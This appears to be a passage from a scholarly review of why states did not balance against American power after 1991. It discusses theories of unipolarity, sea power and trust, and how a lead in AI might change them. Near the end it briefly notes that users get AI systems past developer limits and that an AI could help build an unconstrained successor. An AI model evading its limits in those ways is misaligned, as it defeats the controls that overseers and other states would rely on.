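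Wohlforth's best historical example is Europe in 1811. Five coalitions against Napoleon had failed. Austria and Prussia had become satellites of France, and Russia, the one continental power that could still choose sides, was cooperating with France against Britain. An observer in London might well have concluded that balancing did not work. The sixth coalition succeeded, but only after Napoleon had invaded Russia and lost most of his army. Other states joined once they saw that France was weaker than they had thought.

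Wohlforth counts Napoleon's France as having passed the threshold for a few years, so passing it seems to protect a leader less than his argument requires. A leader past the threshold can still lose its position through one enormous mistake. Its safety depends partly on what other states believe about its strength, and those beliefs can change within months.

Wohlforth defines a unipolar system as one in which a state has passed this threshold. That makes the claim that states do not balance against a unipole nearly true by definition, unless someone can say in advance where the threshold lies. Wohlforth thinks it depends on the number and location of states, but he gives no figure. He does think that the United States would need to be only a little stronger relative to its rivals than Napoleonic France was, even if it lay in Europe or Asia. Lind (2024) similarly complains that work on rising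 and falling powers often fails to specify what qualifies a state as a great power.

*The End of the American Era*, the Cato Institute reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, also argues that a state can be a pole with much less power than crude measures suggest. Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan counted as poles though both were far weaker than the strongest states of their day. That is a fair point about polarity, but Wohlforth's threshold concerns the ability to balance, and Austria-Hungary could be a pole without being able to balance the strongest state.

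The argument also applies only to a rival that wants to match the United States everywhere. Brooks and Wohlforth accepted in 2008 that other powers could contest American forces near their own territory, but they did not count China's build-up as balancing because it did not affect American military primacy as a whole. China could contest American forces near its coast without affecting that primacy, because missiles that can hit an aircraft carrier are much cheaper than a fleet of carriers. The size of the American lead is therefore a good explanation for the lack of a global counterweight, but not for what happens within a thousand kilometres of the Chinese coast.

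### Eight older systems

Waltz and Layne relied almost entirely on modern European history. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) explain in *The Balance of Power in World History* that scholars developed the theory to fit Europe, so European evidence cannot show that it holds elsewhere. In a companion study, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked at eight other international systems over more than 2,000 years, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the warring states of China, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900.

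The contributors asked whether one state came to dominate each system, and whether the others had formed alliances, built up their forces or copied the strongest state's methods to prevent it. One state repeatedly came to dominate, often because of free riding, local quarrels or uncertainty about which state was the real danger. Sometimes states that combined against the old dominant power cleared the way for a new one.

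China before its unification in 221 BCE shows that balancing could work and then fail in the same system. Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* reports that other states successfully resisted the kingdoms of Wei and Qi. When Wei attacked Zhao and later Han, its opponents relieved both by attacking Wei. But the states failed to combine effectively against Qin, which conquered them all.

This is strong evidence against the idea that balances form naturally, but weaker evidence that a lead can become too large to balance against. Rome and Qin were still rising when others failed to stop them, so their histories mostly show that balancing can fail long before a leader is secure. The selection of cases may also exaggerate the failures, because historians know most about the systems that produced great empires. Ancient conquerors also gained farmland and taxpayers from every victory, so each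 victory made the next easier in a way that it no longer does for a modern state.

East Asia is a closer parallel to the period after 1991. Korea and Vietnam lived beside a much stronger China for centuries without forming a coalition to bring it down. But the Manchus, from beyond the north-eastern frontier, took Beijing in 1644 and ruled China for more than 250 years. Coalitions have also unseated established leaders. Assyria was the dominant power of the Middle East when Babylonians and Medes destroyed its capital, Nineveh, in 612 BCE, although one of the two was a rebellious Assyrian subject.

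### The security curve

In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), Fiammenghi tries to fit balancing and submission into one theory. He plots a state's security, meaning its probability of survival, against its power relative to others.

At first, more power makes a state safer, because the state can deter enemies and attract allies. As its power grows, its allies begin to fear its control over them more than they fear the enemy. Some leave, neutral states side against it, and each further gain in power makes it less secure. In 1887, for example, a web of agreements protected Germany, but by 1908 it was much stronger and had fewer friends. Fiammenghi calls the point where security peaks and starts to fall the security threshold. If the state keeps gaining power, it may reach the absolute security threshold, where no possible coalition can defeat it. Other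 states then stop opposing it and align with it, and its security rises again.

In the coalition example, a leader with 40 units is still in the dangerous part of the curve, while one with 50 is at about the second threshold. Fiammenghi also warns against simply counting who joins which side. Denmark and Saxony sided with Napoleon, but what Austria, Britain and Russia did mattered far more to his empire's survival.

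The curve helps to explain what was unusual about 1991. The United States already led a large alliance, and the Soviet Union's collapse moved it far to the right on the curve, so it didn't have to pass gradually through the dangerous part. No government had a period in which it could see American dominance coming and try to prevent it.

Fiammenghi's theory shares the main weakness of Wohlforth's. Fiammenghi gives no scale for the curve, so nobody can say in advance where a particular state stands on it. A leader's position can be inferred only afterwards, from whether other states balance against it, which suggests it is in the middle, or submit, which suggests it has passed the second threshold. The curve is useful for showing how the two theories could both be right, but it does little to test either.

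### How long could the lead last?

A lead too large to challenge today may be small enough to challenge in twenty years. Kupchan, writing in the same book as Wohlforth, agreed that balancing was unlikely but expected unipolarity to end. He thought Europe would grow more united and Americans would tire of the burdens of leadership. Europe has united more slowly than he hoped, but his forecast about American opinion looks better now than it did in 2002.

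*World Out of Balance* drew similar criticism in 2011, when the *Cambridge Review of International Affairs* devoted an issue to it. Simms (2011) summarises the contributions in *Introduction*. Layne thought the United States was overextended and that the 2008 financial crisis would force steep cuts in its military spending. Simon Bromley asked what military primacy was worth when economic power was spreading to other countries. Kupchan again doubted that American voters would keep paying. The military lead has lasted longer than Layne expected, but the economic criticism was sound.

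In the same issue, Erik Voeten accepted that nobody was balancing but argued that American influence could suffer anyway. States that cannot change the distribution of power need not consider it in their decisions, so they are as free to refuse the United States as to help it. He compares two German chancellors. In 1983, with an election approaching, Helmut Kohl accepted American missiles that most Germans wanted to postpone. In 2002 Schröder campaigned against the Iraq war. Voeten suggests that the Soviet threat had restrained Kohl and that nothing comparable restrained Schröder. He does not claim to have proved this, and two cases could not prove it, but he makes a good point that a lead can be too large to balance against and still not secure much cooperation.

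How long the lead lasts also depends on how quickly others can copy it. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, compare two attempts to match the leading state's best weapons. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and within a few years Germany was building comparable ships. China has spent far longer trying to match the American F-22 fighter, even with the help of extensive espionage, and has had particular trouble with jet engines. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that its blueprints are of little use without the laboratories, suppliers and experienced engineers needed to build it, and much of what those engineers know has never been written down.

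This argument is convincing about fighters but less so about power in general. China has made progress with advanced aircraft since 2019, and where it could not copy an American weapon, it often built something else to threaten that weapon.

### Where would a lead in AI fall?

AI has so far been much easier to imitate than the F-22. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in the skills needed to attack and defend computer systems.

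Three to seven months is a very short lead by the standards of military technology. AI also changes the problem of free riding. A country that builds a better fighter jet cannot give one to every friendly state for free, but a developer that releases a strong open-weight model supplies every government in the world at almost no extra cost. One determined follower may therefore be enough to balance against the leader in AI, whereas a military coalition needs several states.

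Both estimates probably understate the leader's advantage. They cover publicly available models, and a developer may have a stronger one that it shares only with its staff or its government. Running a downloaded model also takes computing capacity, so a country short of advanced chips, as China is, can run fewer copies. AI is closer to the jet engine in that having a finished model does not give a state the data, equipment and experience to build the next one.

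Whether the gap stays short depends largely on whether AI speeds up AI research more for the leader than for others. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data from Anthropic, a leading American developer. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

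Suppose a leader is three months ahead when its pace of progress doubles. If its rival's pace also doubles as soon as the rival reaches the same level, the rival stays three months behind, although each side now makes twice as much progress in three months. If the rival's pace never increases, the leader is ahead by 15 months of progress at the old rate after one year, and by 27 months after two.

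Raschka calculated his figure a month after METR's report, and the gap was small, which suggests that rivals are still getting most of the same acceleration. But the figure covers only one point in time, and benchmark scores can make a follower look better than it is in practical work. Knowledge may also still pass easily between developers. According to METR's report, Anthropic withheld much of the most informative evidence because publishing it could speed up others, so part of its lead seems to consist of things a rival could use if it learned them.

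A state must still turn even a clear lead in AI into power, which takes longer with weapons than with software. A new fighter takes well over a decade to go from first designs to service, so a six-month lead in designing it will be gone long before then. But a government could use a better model almost immediately to plan operations, analyse satellite images or find flaws in an opponent's networks. An intruder who gets into those networks during a six-month lead may still have access after the lead is gone.

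In the coalition example, the leader has 40 units and the four others have 15 each. If better AI makes everything the leader has 50 percent more effective, it has the equivalent of 60 units, and all four others together only match it. Six months later they have the same AI, their combined strength rises to 90, and three of them can outweigh the leader as before. The six months in which no coalition could outweigh the leader would matter little if it needed ten years to turn its advantage into ships and aircraft, but a great deal if it could use that time to disable its rivals' forces or prevent them from catching up.

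The usual measures of power might not capture such a change. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that in the last years of the Cold War, the standard indexes left out how complex military technology had become, and therefore much of what was undermining the Soviet Union. Military budgets and output could be just as misleading about AI, either overstating or understating a state's power.

As of December 2026, the public evidence does not show a lead in AI large enough to make balancing hopeless. If such a lead is developing, the state that holds it is still rising in AI, even if it is already the established leader in everything else. Its rivals could not see the Soviet collapse coming, but they can see this advantage growing, and they have reason to act while a response could still work.

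## Did distance make American power less threatening?

A coalition able to outweigh the United States would have needed both Germany and Japan, and neither government seemed to want one. Geography may explain why better than the size of the American lead. Oceans separate the United States from every other major power, and it is hard to move an army across an ocean. The other major powers also have to worry about their neighbours, and a strong but distant country can help them against a dangerous neighbour.

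### The stopping power of water

The first obstacle is the difficulty of invading by sea, which Mearsheimer calls "the stopping power of water". An army that invades by land can bring up fuel and reinforcements by road and rail, and can usually retreat the way it came. If it lands on a hostile coast instead, it starts with only what its ships can carry and must hold a beach or a port while the defender rushes in reserves. Napoleon and Hitler both assembled fleets to invade England across the Channel, which is about 33 kilometres wide at its narrowest, but neither tried. The Allies crossed it the other way in June 1944 and landed about 156,000 soldiers in Normandy on the first day, but they controlled the sea and the air, they had Britain as a base, and most of the German army was fighting the Soviet Union.

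The base in Britain was essential. *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, Frendem's (2016) doctoral thesis on European diplomacy, observes that states separated by water usually cannot use their power against each other without allies. The United States gathered its forces in Saudi Arabia before the Gulf War of 1991 and in Kuwait before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Without a friendly government in the region, it would have had to fight its way ashore.

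Geography may also affect what a strong state wants. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, argue that land powers build armies to protect and perhaps expand their territory, while sea powers build navies mainly to protect and expand trade. The Industrial Revolution strengthened the trade motive because, as *By Land or by Sea* (2025) points out, a state could then gain power far more easily from commerce than from wars that destroyed wealth. Other governments may resent a sea power's grip on markets, but Levy and Thompson think this resentment is trivial compared with the fear of invasion. They quote the British writer Norman Angell, who explained in 1915 why the world feared German militarism more than British sea power: "'marinism' does not encroach on social and political freedom and militarism does."

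Angell's claim did not hold for Indians under British rule in 1915, or for the Chinese, whose rivers British gunboats patrolled. Levy and Thompson avoid this objection by limiting their claim to relations between great powers. Weaker states have more to fear from a navy. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) found that states which invest disproportionately in sea power project power farther and enjoy more diplomatic recognition, but are also more likely to start disputes. They argue that leaders with a navy are tempted to intervene in distant places where they have little at stake. Serbia and Iraq had good reason to fear American power after 1991, even if France and Japan did not.

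### Neighbours and protectors

Frendem bases a theory of alliances on the idea that a great power faces two kinds of threat. A potential hegemon might subjugate everyone, while a neighbour might take a province or a sphere of influence. The smaller threat is much more common and can be just as deadly to its victim. Austria, Prussia and Russia eliminated the Polish state between 1772 and 1795, though none of them dominated Europe.

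Balancing against the potential hegemon can increase the danger from neighbours, because it uses money and soldiers that a state needs on its own frontier and gives a hostile neighbour the chance to ally with the hegemon. Bandwagoning brings protection against the neighbour but makes it easier for the hegemon to dominate everyone. According to Frendem, governments weigh these risks and sometimes mix the two strategies.

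Frendem tested the theory on European great powers between 1683 and 1913, not on a world with one superpower, but the theory also plausibly explains the behaviour of several American allies after 1991. Poland and Japan could side with Washington without making an American conquest any likelier, because an ocean separated them from the United States. If they had opposed Washington, Poland would have faced Russia alone, and Japan would have faced China and North Korea alone.

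The theory also helps explain why Eurasian powers rarely build fleets to match a leading sea power. These powers threaten one another, so they have to pay for armies first.

But worry about neighbours cannot explain why every state failed to balance against the United States. Germany in the 1990s had friendly states on all its borders, and Russia was in no condition to attack it. France was even safer. If only a dangerous neighbour had kept them from balancing, they should have started then. Instead they cut their armies, which fits much better with the argument that the ocean made American power less threatening.

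### Five centuries of coalitions

Levy and Thompson tested these ideas on the last five centuries. They treat Europe and the wider maritime world as two systems with different leaders. Strength on land determined who led in Europe. The leaders at sea include the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States now. Comparing leaders over such a long period requires a count of warships. Thompson and George Modelski had already published one that goes back to 1494.

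For each system, they looked at how often great powers formed alliances against the leader and how many joined. For the maritime system, they also compared these alliances with those that great powers formed with the leader.

Coalitions against the leading power were frequent in Europe and much less frequent in the maritime system. As naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, the opposite of what Waltz and Layne would expect. Great powers also allied with the leading naval power more often, and in larger numbers, than they allied against it. Levy and Thompson conclude that balance-of-power theory describes Europe, and perhaps other continents, but not the world's oceans. If they are right, the lack of a coalition against the United States is not surprising.

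Levy and Thompson (2007) reported in a conference paper that even in Europe, great powers systematically opposed leading land powers only when those powers came close to dominating the continent. Waltz treated balancing as a general rule, but this finding narrows it to strong armies within marching distance, whereas the United States after 1991 was strong but far away.

States did sometimes form coalitions against a leading naval power. France and Spain fought Britain together during the American War of Independence, the Dutch joined later, and Britain lost thirteen of its colonies. But the coalition formed when Britain was already in trouble, and France and Spain wanted to recover earlier losses, so fear of British naval power was only one of several motives.

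The correlation may also be explained by the expense of building a navy. *Sea Power*, a study published by the Mercatus Center, an American research centre, used data on more than two dozen navies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to test a model of naval competition. In the model, naval power is more concentrated than land power because navies have high fixed costs. A country needs dockyards, gun foundries and trained crews before its first battleship is of any use. States facing a dominant fleet may therefore stay out of coalitions because catching up costs too much, even if the fleet frightens them. Wohlforth makes the same argument about the American lead. Levy and Thompson's figures on coalitions would be much the same whether states thought the fleet harmless or unbeatable.

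### Blagden's objections

In 2011 David Blagden raised three objections to the study in *International Security*, the journal that had published it.

The study cannot separate the effect of island position from that of naval strategy. Britain and the United States have been the leading sea powers for most of the last three hundred years, and water protects both countries as well as their potential rivals. Other states may have tolerated these two powers because they chose navies over large armies, or because any army they raised would have had to cross the sea. The distinction matters a good deal for the United States, which has long kept a powerful army as well as the world's strongest navy. If choosing a navy over a large army reassures other states, American power should have alarmed them more than British power did.

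The Netherlands is the best case for separating the effect of sea power from the effect of distance, because it was a sea power with land frontiers. France and England attacked it together in 1672. Louis XIV wanted to expand into the Low Countries and Charles II wanted French money and Dutch trade, so this looks more like predation than balancing. Still, the attack gives little support to the idea that a navy and a trading economy are enough to protect a state from attack.

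Blagden also objected that the study counts alliances but not arms build-ups, so it misses the battle fleet that Germany built before 1914, one of the most determined attempts by any great power to counter Britain. His remaining objection concerns sea denial, which means making waters too dangerous for a stronger fleet without trying to control them. In the 1880s the Jeune École, a group of French naval officers, wanted to use cheap torpedo boats against British battleships. China has done something similar with missiles and submarines. A state that can balance this cheaply has less need of allies, so the lack of coalitions at sea may partly reflect successful sea denial.

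There are still good reasons to count alliances. Treaties leave records that scholars can compare over five centuries, whereas the purpose of a sixteenth-century shipbuilding programme is often unclear. The question in the study's title is also only whether states *ally* against the leading global power, and the study's answer to it holds up fairly well against Blagden's criticism. But Germany before 1914 and China today both armed in response to a leading sea power, so the broader conclusion that such powers do not provoke balancing is wrong.

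### American forces on the other side of the ocean

Layne doubts that distance makes the United States an exception to the rule that hegemons provoke balancing. His main reason is that some American forces are stationed in Europe and East Asia, where no water separates them from other major powers.

Most American forces abroad are there because the host governments want them, and they have left when some governments changed their minds. France told its allies in 1966 to remove their troops and headquarters, and they were gone by the following spring. The Philippine Senate rejected a new agreement on American bases in 1991, and the United States Navy left Subic Bay in 1992. By contrast, when Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, Soviet tanks drove into Budapest. A protector from overseas is easier to dismiss than one with a land route, partly because it would find it hard to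 supply its garrison without the host's cooperation.

Russia and China never invited these forces and cannot send them home. American bases in Poland or Japan largely cancel the advantage of distance for them, and Layne's objection is much stronger in their case. Russia and China are also the two major powers that have armed against the United States.

He also points out that neighbours have often put aside their rivalries to stop a would-be hegemon. England and the Netherlands fought three wars between 1652 and 1674, yet they were allies against Louis XIV by 1689. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and went to war beside both in 1914. Soviet and Chinese soldiers killed each other along the Ussuri River in 1969, but Moscow and Beijing later settled their border, and both have since been able to concentrate more of their forces elsewhere.

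These examples show that states can balance against a serious enough threat despite local quarrels. But Louis XIV and Wilhelm II ruled countries on the European mainland, with armies that could march on their neighbours. States may put their rivalries aside only when the danger is that close. The argument about neighbours therefore depends heavily on the argument about water, because a regional rival looks more dangerous than the leader only if the leader is unlikely to invade.

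### What AI could do from across an ocean

A state could use much of the power it gained from a lead in AI without sending forces overseas. Governments already break into foreign networks, intercept communications and try to influence foreign voters from their own territory. More capable AI could help them do all of this on a larger scale, and the target's distance would make little difference.

A discovery announced in December 2026 shows what such reach might look like. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. Banks and ministries worldwide rely on many of the same algorithms, so a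 weakness in one can expose a government in Asia as easily as one in North America.

The companies also said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are algorithms designed to withstand attack by future quantum computers. They withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The agency also saw no immediate threat.

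In this episode, the companies told the American government first, and the United States briefed Britain. A government that was not told has to guess how exposed it is, which may worry it more than a fleet it can count. But any country can adopt the post-quantum standards, or design its own, without building a navy or finding an ally. The change takes time because old algorithms are embedded in much equipment, and it cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. Even so, a state can close this kind of gap far more cheaply than it could match an American carrier group.

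Breaking into a country's networks also doesn't give an attacker control of the country. On the morning that Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, including many that Ukrainian forces relied on. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. But Ukraine found other ways to communicate and kept fighting, and Russia still needed soldiers to take each town. An AI leader that wanted to collect taxes, run a police force or hold a mine on another continent would need to send people or machines there and keep them supplied, and an ocean still hinders that nearly as much as it did in 1944.

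Governments want to protect more than territory, however. Levy and Thompson name constitutional integrity alongside it as a state's highest priority, and governments fear large armies partly because these can depose leaders and impose new political systems. Distant powers have sometimes deposed a leader without a large army. In 1953 American and British intelligence officers helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, by working with Iranian officers and paying for crowds in the streets. Such operations have depended on the target government being weak or divided. If AI made them effective against major powers, leaders of those powers could no longer rely on an ocean to protect what they care about most. An AI system that could locate another state's nuclear forces would be even more alarming, because it would threaten the country's survival without any troops landing.

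The argument about neighbours would change less. India would still have Chinese troops on its northern border, and an AI leader could offer to help protect Indian networks, much as the United States now protects its allies' territory. But that leader would depend less on its allies, because it could run many of its operations from home. Host governments would then lose some of the influence they now have from being able to close a base.

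The leader would also lose some of its own protection. *By Land or by Sea* notes that the British economy came through the Napoleonic Wars unscathed while most of Europe suffered extensive damage, and that the American economy did the same in both world wars. A rival with weaker AI might be unable to stop an American operation but still able to retaliate with a cyberattack that shut down American hospitals or power stations. That risk would give Washington a reason for restraint that it has seldom had when fighting overseas.

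## Did other states trust American intentions?

The United States could do other countries great harm without sending an army across an ocean. Its allies relied on its protection and its market, so they had to consider how Washington would use their dependence. In January 1992, President George H. W. Bush told Congress that other countries did not dread American primacy, because "the world trusts us with power".

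Many scholars also explain the absence of a coalition against the United States by other states' trust in American intentions, but they disagree about whether that trust came from institutions or from good behaviour. One reckless president could have destroyed trust based on good behaviour, but trust based on institutions should have survived.

### Institutions, self-restraint, territory and democracy

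*Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (Ikenberry 1998) argues that the United States made its power tolerable by binding itself to institutions. In 1945 it was strong enough to dominate Western Europe and Japan or to abandon them, and they feared both. Instead it worked through NATO, the Bretton Woods financial institutions and shared trade rules, and in return its partners accepted its leadership. Ikenberry compares this arrangement to a constitution, under which the losers of an election accept the result because the winners cannot use the army or tax authorities to destroy them.

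In Ikenberry's account, a strong state has two reasons to accept limits on its power. It expects its lead to shrink and wants favourable rules in place by then. Keeping order through rules also takes less effort than relying on constant bribes and threats. The openness of American politics makes the country's promise to respect such limits more believable, because foreign governments can follow the debates in Washington and lobby there. Ikenberry gives the example of Japan, which the Clinton administration pressed from 1993 to accept numerical targets for imports and threatened with sanctions over American cars. Japan largely resisted, with help from European protests and from the new WTO, whose rules barred the United States from imposing trade sanctions unilaterally.

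Walt puts less faith in institutions. He argues that the United States worked through them during the Cold War because it needed help against the Soviet Union, and lost interest in them once the danger had passed. In 2001 it chose not to fight in Afghanistan through NATO. An American official explained that the fewer people you rely on, "the fewer permissions you have to get".

Walt thinks trust depends mainly on what the leader does from year to year. In his chapter of *America Unrivaled*, he recommends a "buddy system" in which the United States would use large-scale force only if it could persuade at least one other major power to join. British support alone would not normally be enough. He also wants Washington to make real concessions, since any state can offer kind words. The Clinton administration did this when it dropped its opposition to having a German run the International Monetary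 Fund.

Paul offers a more modest reason, that no major power feared for its existence as a sovereign state. The United States defended existing borders and did not need to annex land to become richer or stronger. States could trust it in this sense without liking its policies. In a passage that Layne quotes, Paul also said this trust could end if the United States turned to "empire building that challenges the sovereignty and territorial integrity" of many states.

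The remaining version rests on shared democracy. John Owen, another contributor to Ikenberry's book, argues that politicians fear a powerful state when they expect it to impose a political order they reject. After Mussolini fell in 1943, Italian communists feared the United States and welcomed Soviet gains, while Christian Democrats felt the reverse, although both groups faced the same two powers. The theory helps to explain why China resists American primacy and Japan does not. It explains Vietnam less well, since Vietnam's communist government has sought closer ties with Washington because it worries about China. Owen allows for such cases, because a government that fears invasion will accept allies whatever their ideology.

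### Intentions can change

Waltz and Layne think these arguments rely too much on intentions, which can change overnight. Layne cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who warned in 1978 that "minds can be changed, new leaders can come to power". Armed forces take decades to build, so a government planning its defences has to look well beyond the current American president. If a country misjudged a leading state that had no counterweight, nobody could rescue it. Other countries should therefore demand more proof of good intentions as the leading state grows more powerful, but such proof also becomes harder to give.

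Layne also doubts that institutions ever bound the United States tightly. In 1952 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, wanted to consult the Europeans "without limiting U.S. freedom of action unduly". Layne lists the Suez, Berlin and Cuban missile crises among the occasions when Washington acted alone. He also disputes the argument that democracy reassures other states, pointing to 1914, when Britain and France went to war with a Germany that he considers democratic. This is a poor example, much weaker than his evidence about consultation, because the German chancellor answered to the emperor and not to parliament.

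One sign that other states trusted American intentions is that Germany and Japan kept their alliances with the United States after the Soviet threat had gone. In April 1996 the American and Japanese governments also agreed to work together more closely on defence. Germany and Japan both had American troops on their soil, so they had a lot to lose if they were wrong about American intentions.

But a country may stay with a protector it distrusts because leaving would be worse. We cannot tell from the 1990s which motive mattered more, since trust was high and countries also had much to lose by leaving. The years after the invasion of Iraq are more informative because trust fell sharply.

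### Iraq

In surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, the share of Germans with a favourable view of the United States fell from about 60 percent in 2002 to 45 percent shortly after the invasion of Iraq in 2003. French opinion fell by a similar amount. In a 2006 Harris poll that Layne cites, Europeans considered the United States a greater threat to international stability than China or Iran. Layne argues that the war shattered the belief that the United States was content with the world as it was.

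No military coalition followed, and the diplomatic opposition to the war soon faded. Brooks and Wohlforth found no sign of balancing in that opposition. Jervis (2019) recalls that the lack of balancing led scholars to wonder whether balance-of-power theory was obsolete or wrong.

The polls may have measured disapproval of the United States rather than fear of it. A German who thought the invasion of Iraq illegal and stupid did not therefore expect the United States to attack Germany. The war badly weakened the claim that general goodwill had prevented a coalition against the United States, because much of the goodwill disappeared and still no coalition formed. It did little to weaken Paul's narrower claim, that no coalition formed because the other major powers did not fear for their own sovereignty. The United States had overthrown Iraq's government but did not annex the country, and the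 French government did not think France would be invaded next.

Other governments could also hope that American policy would change. In 2009 Ikenberry and colleagues asked how much of American conduct since 2001 reflected the Bush administration and how much reflected unipolarity itself. European voters seem to have blamed Bush. Pew found that the share of Germans with a favourable view of the United States rose from 31 percent in 2008 to 64 percent in 2009, after Barack Obama took office. An American president serves for eight years at most, and a coalition able to match the United States would have taken far longer to build, so the change of leaders that Jervis warned about also gave the allies a reason to wait.

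### Tariffs and Greenland

The second Trump administration has tested trust more severely, because it has used American power directly against allies. In 2025 it raised tariffs on nearly all of them. The European Union accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports to the United States. Japan accepted the same rate and promised to invest $550 billion in the United States.

Ikenberry used Japan's resistance in the 1990s to show that institutions protected weaker partners. By 2025 the WTO was of little use to Japan, because the United States had refused for years to approve new appeal judges, leaving too few to hear a case since December 2019. That year Japan conceded much more to the United States than it had refused to concede to Clinton.

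The dispute over Greenland is relevant to Paul's version because it concerns territory. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out taking the island by force. That December, Danish military intelligence warned that the United States no longer ruled out using force even against allies. In January 2026, after several European countries had sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland, Trump threatened eight of them with tariffs unless Denmark agreed to sell the island. Within days he withdrew the threat and said he would not use force. That month, American forces also seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York for trial.

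Sending soldiers to Greenland is probably the closest American allies have come to hard balancing. Their governments described the deployment as a contribution to Arctic security, and the troops were too few to hold the island or change the military balance. But American forces could not have taken Greenland without confronting soldiers from several NATO members, which would have made a seizure more politically damaging for the United States.

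In the spring of 2025 Pew found that favourable views of the United States had fallen in 15 of 24 countries within a year, by 20 points or more in Canada, Mexico, Poland and Sweden. More than half of the Canadians it polled named the United States as the greatest threat to their country, and more than half also named it as Canada's most important ally.

The Canadian answers make sense if an alliance can rest on dependence as well as trust. No ally has left NATO or ended its defence treaty with Washington. Polish opinion of the United States fell steeply, but Poland still borders Russia. Shared democracy did not protect Canada or Denmark from American threats, and Walt's policy of self-restraint cannot explain why allies stayed after the United States had largely abandoned it.

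Paul's explanation has held up best, though it is less secure than it was after Iraq. Denmark has had reason to expect an American attempt to take its territory, but most major powers still have none. These events are also recent. If allies did decide to arm against the United States, the results would not show within two years, and the early stages would look much like the rearmament against Russia already under way.

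### Could an AI leader reassure its rivals?

A state with a large lead in AI would have to persuade rivals, as well as allies, that it did not threaten their survival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States might do this. By restraint they mean deciding not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made it easy. They doubt that AI will make possible a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one state to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and to keep that position. But a rival that believed such a lead was possible might attack first.

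The fact that private companies build American AI may not reassure other states much. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Those writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

A costly signal can reassure a rival because a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to send it, but such signals work badly here. Suppose that each side would lose 10 in a war now, and that dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The leader could try to prove its restraint by destroying something valuable. A restrained leader would give up as much as 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive leader would give up as much as 110, because avoiding the war would also bring it dominance. The aggressive leader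 can therefore copy any sacrifice that a restrained one is willing to make, so the rival learns nothing from it.

A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its word is more promising. If the penalty were at least 100, even an aggressive leader would keep its promise, so the rival would not need to know which kind of leader it faced. But a penalty that large is hard to find. The usual one is damage to a country's reputation, which a state that could dominate everyone might care little about. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

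Patell and Guest therefore consider putting valuable assets where the leader would lose them if it attacked. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise not to attack, the host could seize or destroy them. But AI might make the United States so rich that losing the chips hardly mattered, and a leader strong enough to crush its rival might also be able to take them back.

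The other approach is to remove the option of attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. A developer might build AI that can't design decisive weapons, or that refuses to help with them no matter who asks. Engineers might also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, or that switch off inside another country's airspace. Such a guarantee would be more reliable than a promise because it would hold even if the leading state's intentions changed.

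Nobody yet knows how to put reliable limits on what an AI system will do. Users regularly get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent. A rival state would have to check the systems it knew about and confirm that no secret ones existed, which could mean tracking most of the computing capacity in the United States. Even a system that refused to design weapons could make discoveries that people turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

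### When a restrained leader might turn aggressive

Even a rival that believes the current leader may worry about the next one. Patell and Guest work out how much of this doubt a rival could tolerate. Let p be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, c the rival's cost of fighting now, and V its loss if the leader later exploits it. Fighting costs c for certain, while waiting costs V with probability p, or pV on average. The rival holds back only if pV is no greater than c, which means

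p ≤ c/V.

With c = 10 and V = 100, the rival does better to wait only if p is at most 0.1. At p = 0.05, it loses 5 on average by waiting, which is less than the 10 it would lose by fighting. At p = 0.2, it loses 20 on average by waiting, so it does better to fight. If it would lose 50 in a war, perhaps because the war would probably turn nuclear, it could tolerate a p as high as 0.5.

A limit of 0.1 is strict, because a leader with a 4 percent chance of turning aggressive each year would exceed it by the third year. In 2015, Denmark would have had little reason to think that an American president would threaten its territory, but one did within about ten years. Rivals that saw this happen to an American ally may find it hard to put their own risk below 0.1.

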